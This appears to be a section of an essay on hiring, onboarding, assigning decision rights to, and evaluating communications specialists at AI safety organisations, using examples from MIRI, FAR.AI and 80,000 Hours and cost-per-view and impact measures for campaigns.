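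Participants in one online discussion said that organisations linked to effective altruism reportedly struggle to fill communications posts even though many people apply, but nobody in the discussion had figures. If the report is right, the applicants may lack the skills, want more money or be rejected for an outlook that has little to do with the job.

FAR.AI's selection process gives candidates a better chance to show what they can do through a screening call, an interview, a task and a work trial, followed by references. A good task would ask candidates to turn a two-page finding into a headline and a 100-word account, and to name one person who should read it. A researcher can mark the account for false impressions and someone from the intended audience can mark it for clarity, without either seeing the other's marks.

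### Whether agreement should be a condition

An organisation that hires only specialists who share its outlook may lose the outside view it wanted. Someone who already expects AI to kill everyone may have as much trouble as the researchers imagining how the argument sounds to a sceptical county official. Like-minded staff can also still disagree, as MIRI's did about their audience for much of 2024.

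A safety organisation has good reasons to ask specialists for some agreement with its views. A spokesperson who calls for a worldwide halt without believing in one is misleading the audience, and will probably sound unconvincing when asked hard questions. A specialist who thinks the subject is absurd may steer every campaign towards something else. MIRI was building a team of a few people, where one such colleague could do a lot of damage.

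These reasons apply less to people who do not speak in public. An analyst who measures whether a campaign worked need not believe in its goal, and may do the job better without much attachment to it, because someone who wants a campaign to succeed is likely to judge weak evidence favourably. MIRI could reasonably have relaxed the condition for its analyst post. FAR.AI asked less of its deputy, for whom familiarity with AI, technology or policy was only "nice to have", although all public writing had to reflect the institute's values.

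An organisation could ask every candidate to accept its standards of honesty and to take the risk seriously enough to study it, but ask only spokespeople to agree with its main demand. In interviews, it might ask candidates to make the best case against its strategy and count a good answer in their favour.

### What drives outsiders away

Several people who tried to work in the field have described an unwelcoming culture. In a comment on Transformer's article about the movement's need for ordinary people, one reader wrote that newcomers who doubt the predictions of doom are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". Another said that outsiders take courses, write and volunteer before an organisation finally hires them, and then find a culture so insular that it wastes their skills.

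An outside communicator reported a similar experience after applying for a job at the funder Open Philanthropy. He supported his application with an essay and a video about how effective altruists could communicate better, but was rejected. He described the movement as self-serious and dismissive of what others thought of it, and said it had turned away several earlier attempts to take part. He also thought its members confused the standards for people who do the work with those for potential supporters, who may not need to follow every calculation.

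Akshyae Singh of the Frame Fellowship complained to Transformer that people in the field rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. This habit is especially hard on communicators, because they often can't prove that a campaign will work until someone has tried it.

These accounts come from people with reasons to be disappointed, and two are anonymous comments, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Insiders also have a case. One reader replied to Transformer that unemployment was a problem of AI governance rather than safety, and that it made no sense to "centre the most affected" when extinction would affect everyone. A newcomer who wants to campaign about unemployment may therefore meet a real disagreement about what the organisation is for. Leaders should explain such a disagreement when they offer the job, and they can turn down a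 proposal without treating its author as stupid.

A lawyer who commented on the Transformer article worried that researchers spend years on a problem and expect unnamed others to deal with law and policy. The lawyer asked whether researchers could at least identify those people and write for them, which is a change they could make at once. A specialist can do much more with a report if its author has already named its first three readers.

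### The first three months

A new specialist needs to learn enough to be useful while still noticing what insiders have stopped seeing. The following plan is meant to achieve both, but nobody has tested it in an AI safety organisation.

In the first two or three weeks, the specialist reads perhaps 200 pages of background material. This should include the organisation's best work, the most serious criticism of it, the claim sheets for its main findings and an honest account of its last two campaigns. While reading, the specialist lists every term that needed explaining and every argument that seemed unconvincing, because the list will be hard to recreate in six months.

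The specialist then interviews about ten researchers. Useful questions include which of their findings journalists most often get wrong, what evidence would change their mind, and which sentence they would refuse to put their name to. The specialist should also ask who could use their work. If a researcher doesn't know, finding those users can be one of the specialist's first tasks.

From the second month, the specialist works at full pay on one real decision, which should matter but be reversible. For example, a group might have found a fault in a widely used model and have $40,000 to spend on acting on the finding. The specialist recommends either a public campaign or private briefings for the 12 officials who write the testing rules, and writes down predictions, such as "at least five of the 12 will accept a meeting within a month". The head of the group makes the decision and gives reasons.

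A trial on one decision cannot show whether a specialist has good judgement, because luck affects the result too much. But both sides can check the predictions made during the trial, which is useful because public relations specialists often misjudge what will persuade people. The trial also shows whether the specialist asks for evidence and whether the researchers answer emails. The contract should let either side leave at the end without embarrassment.

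In the last fortnight, the specialist writes two or three pages criticising the current strategy, identifying the audience it neglects, the assumption most likely to be wrong and the activity they would stop first. MIRI has said it values discussion with technical audiences because only they can hold it to a high standard. Those audiences can judge its arguments, but they are poorly placed to notice when a legislator's staff stop reading on the first page.

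Asking everyone for dissent makes disagreeing safer, since nobody has to volunteer to be difficult. The request can also become a formality, so the head should reply in writing within two weeks, accept or reject each point with a reason, and share both the written dissent and the reply with the board.

### Who decides what

Decision rights are agreed rules about who decides, who must be consulted and who can veto. The allocation below is a proposal for an organisation with a head, a communications lead and at least one technical reviewer.

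| Matter | Who decides | Who must be consulted | Who can veto | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The head | Researchers and the communications lead, before the options narrow | The board | Researchers know more about what a policy would do, and the specialist may know more about its chance of passing |
| Audiences | The communications lead | Policy staff and researchers | The head | One person has to be able to end an argument that would otherwise delay everything |
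| Wording | The communications lead | The researcher whose work it describes | The speaker, for words in their own name | Committees write badly, but nobody should have to say something they do not believe |
| Factual claims | A technical reviewer | The author of the finding | The same reviewer | Accuracy should not depend on rank or on a launch date |
| Crisis statements | The head or a named deputy | The communications lead, the reviewer and a lawyer if necessary | The reviewer, on facts only | The organisation needs one voice within an hour or two |

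Most disagreements will be about whether a choice of words changes the factual claim. Suppose the communications lead wants to call a model that broke out of a test "rogue". The researcher objects that the word suggests a plan, and the lead replies that it is only a vivid adjective. They could show the sentence to ten people and ask what the model did. If several say that it had been plotting, the word makes a factual claim and the reviewer decides whether to use it. If they say that it did something its makers had not allowed, the communications lead decides.

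A reviewer who dislikes publicity could find something imprecise in every sentence, so a reviewer who vetoes a sentence must supply wording they would accept. The communications lead could also abuse the right to choose audiences, for instance by deciding that the organisation should now speak only to parents. That would amount to a change of goal, which the head's veto is meant to prevent.

An agency or part-time adviser should have fewer rights. Either can recommend audiences and draft wording, but an employee should approve anything that goes out under the organisation's name. In a group of four, one person may have to fill two roles, but nobody should check a claim they wrote.

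After six months, the head can list the ten most important decisions and note who actually made each one. If the communications lead was supposed to choose audiences but learned of three campaigns from the newsletter, the organisation isn't following its table of who decides what.

### Judging the work

Views or viewing time per dollar are the easiest figures to collect. 80,000 Hours reported that its first two long films of 2025 cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour of engagement, including staff time. Mox justified its fellowship with an estimate that AI safety videos average about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar, or $0.50 an hour. That average describes existing creators, so it is weak evidence about what 20 new ones would achieve.

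Such figures can help a group choose between two ways of distributing the same video to the same people, but they are of little use in judging whether the video did any good. In a comment on the ranking in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Percy argued that "cost per view" would be a more accurate title, because YouTube is an advertising medium and does not measure whether viewers understood. Lucia, another commenter, suggested tracing the path from money and time, through the video and its viewers, to a change in the world.

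*Stop chasing views* puts the same point in a formula:

impact = number of views × impact per view

A video usually has to change a viewer's mind to have any impact, and the viewer then has to act. Suppose two videos cost $20,000 each. The first gets a million views, and one viewer in 2,000 emails a legislator, which makes 500 emails at $40 each. The second gets 100,000 views, but 2.5% of viewers send an email, roughly the rate that *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* reports for a video devoted to that request. That makes 2,500 emails at $8 each, five times as many as the first video produced, from a tenth of the views.

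| Measure | How to collect it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Views or minutes per dollar | Platform statistics and the accounts | Whether anyone understood |
| Recall | A week later, ask people what the message claimed | Whether they believed it |
| Changed opinion | Compare randomly chosen groups who did and did not see it, ideally a month later | Whether they will do anything |
| Action | Count emails, calls or visits through a link used only for that message | Whether the right people heard from them |
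| Policy effect | Write down the clause or vote sought in advance, then interview legislative staff afterwards | How much other causes contributed |

As in the anti-smoking studies, people who already agree with a message may remember it better. A group that pays to show a video can withhold it from a random set of towns, then ask the same questions there and in the towns where it was shown. MIRI found in 2024 that it was hard to measure the effect of its opinion articles, podcasts and interviews, so it continued with all of them. That was sensible at first, but a group that always runs all its activities at once will not learn which ones to drop.

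The measures should also match what a specialist controls. FAR.AI wanted its senior manager to obtain one to three good media placements a quarter "with accurate framing". This is a fair early target, and better than a simple count because it excludes misleading articles. After a year, the organisation can reasonably ask whether the work has changed opinion or led to action. It should be slow to blame one person for a failed bill, since a bill could fail because a committee chair retires.

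Counting output, such as video views, works worst for judging advice about strategy. A specialist who persuades an organisation to cancel a $60,000 video and arrange six meetings generates no views. To credit the specialist's advice, the organisation needs a record of its original plan, what the specialist advised and what happened at the meetings.
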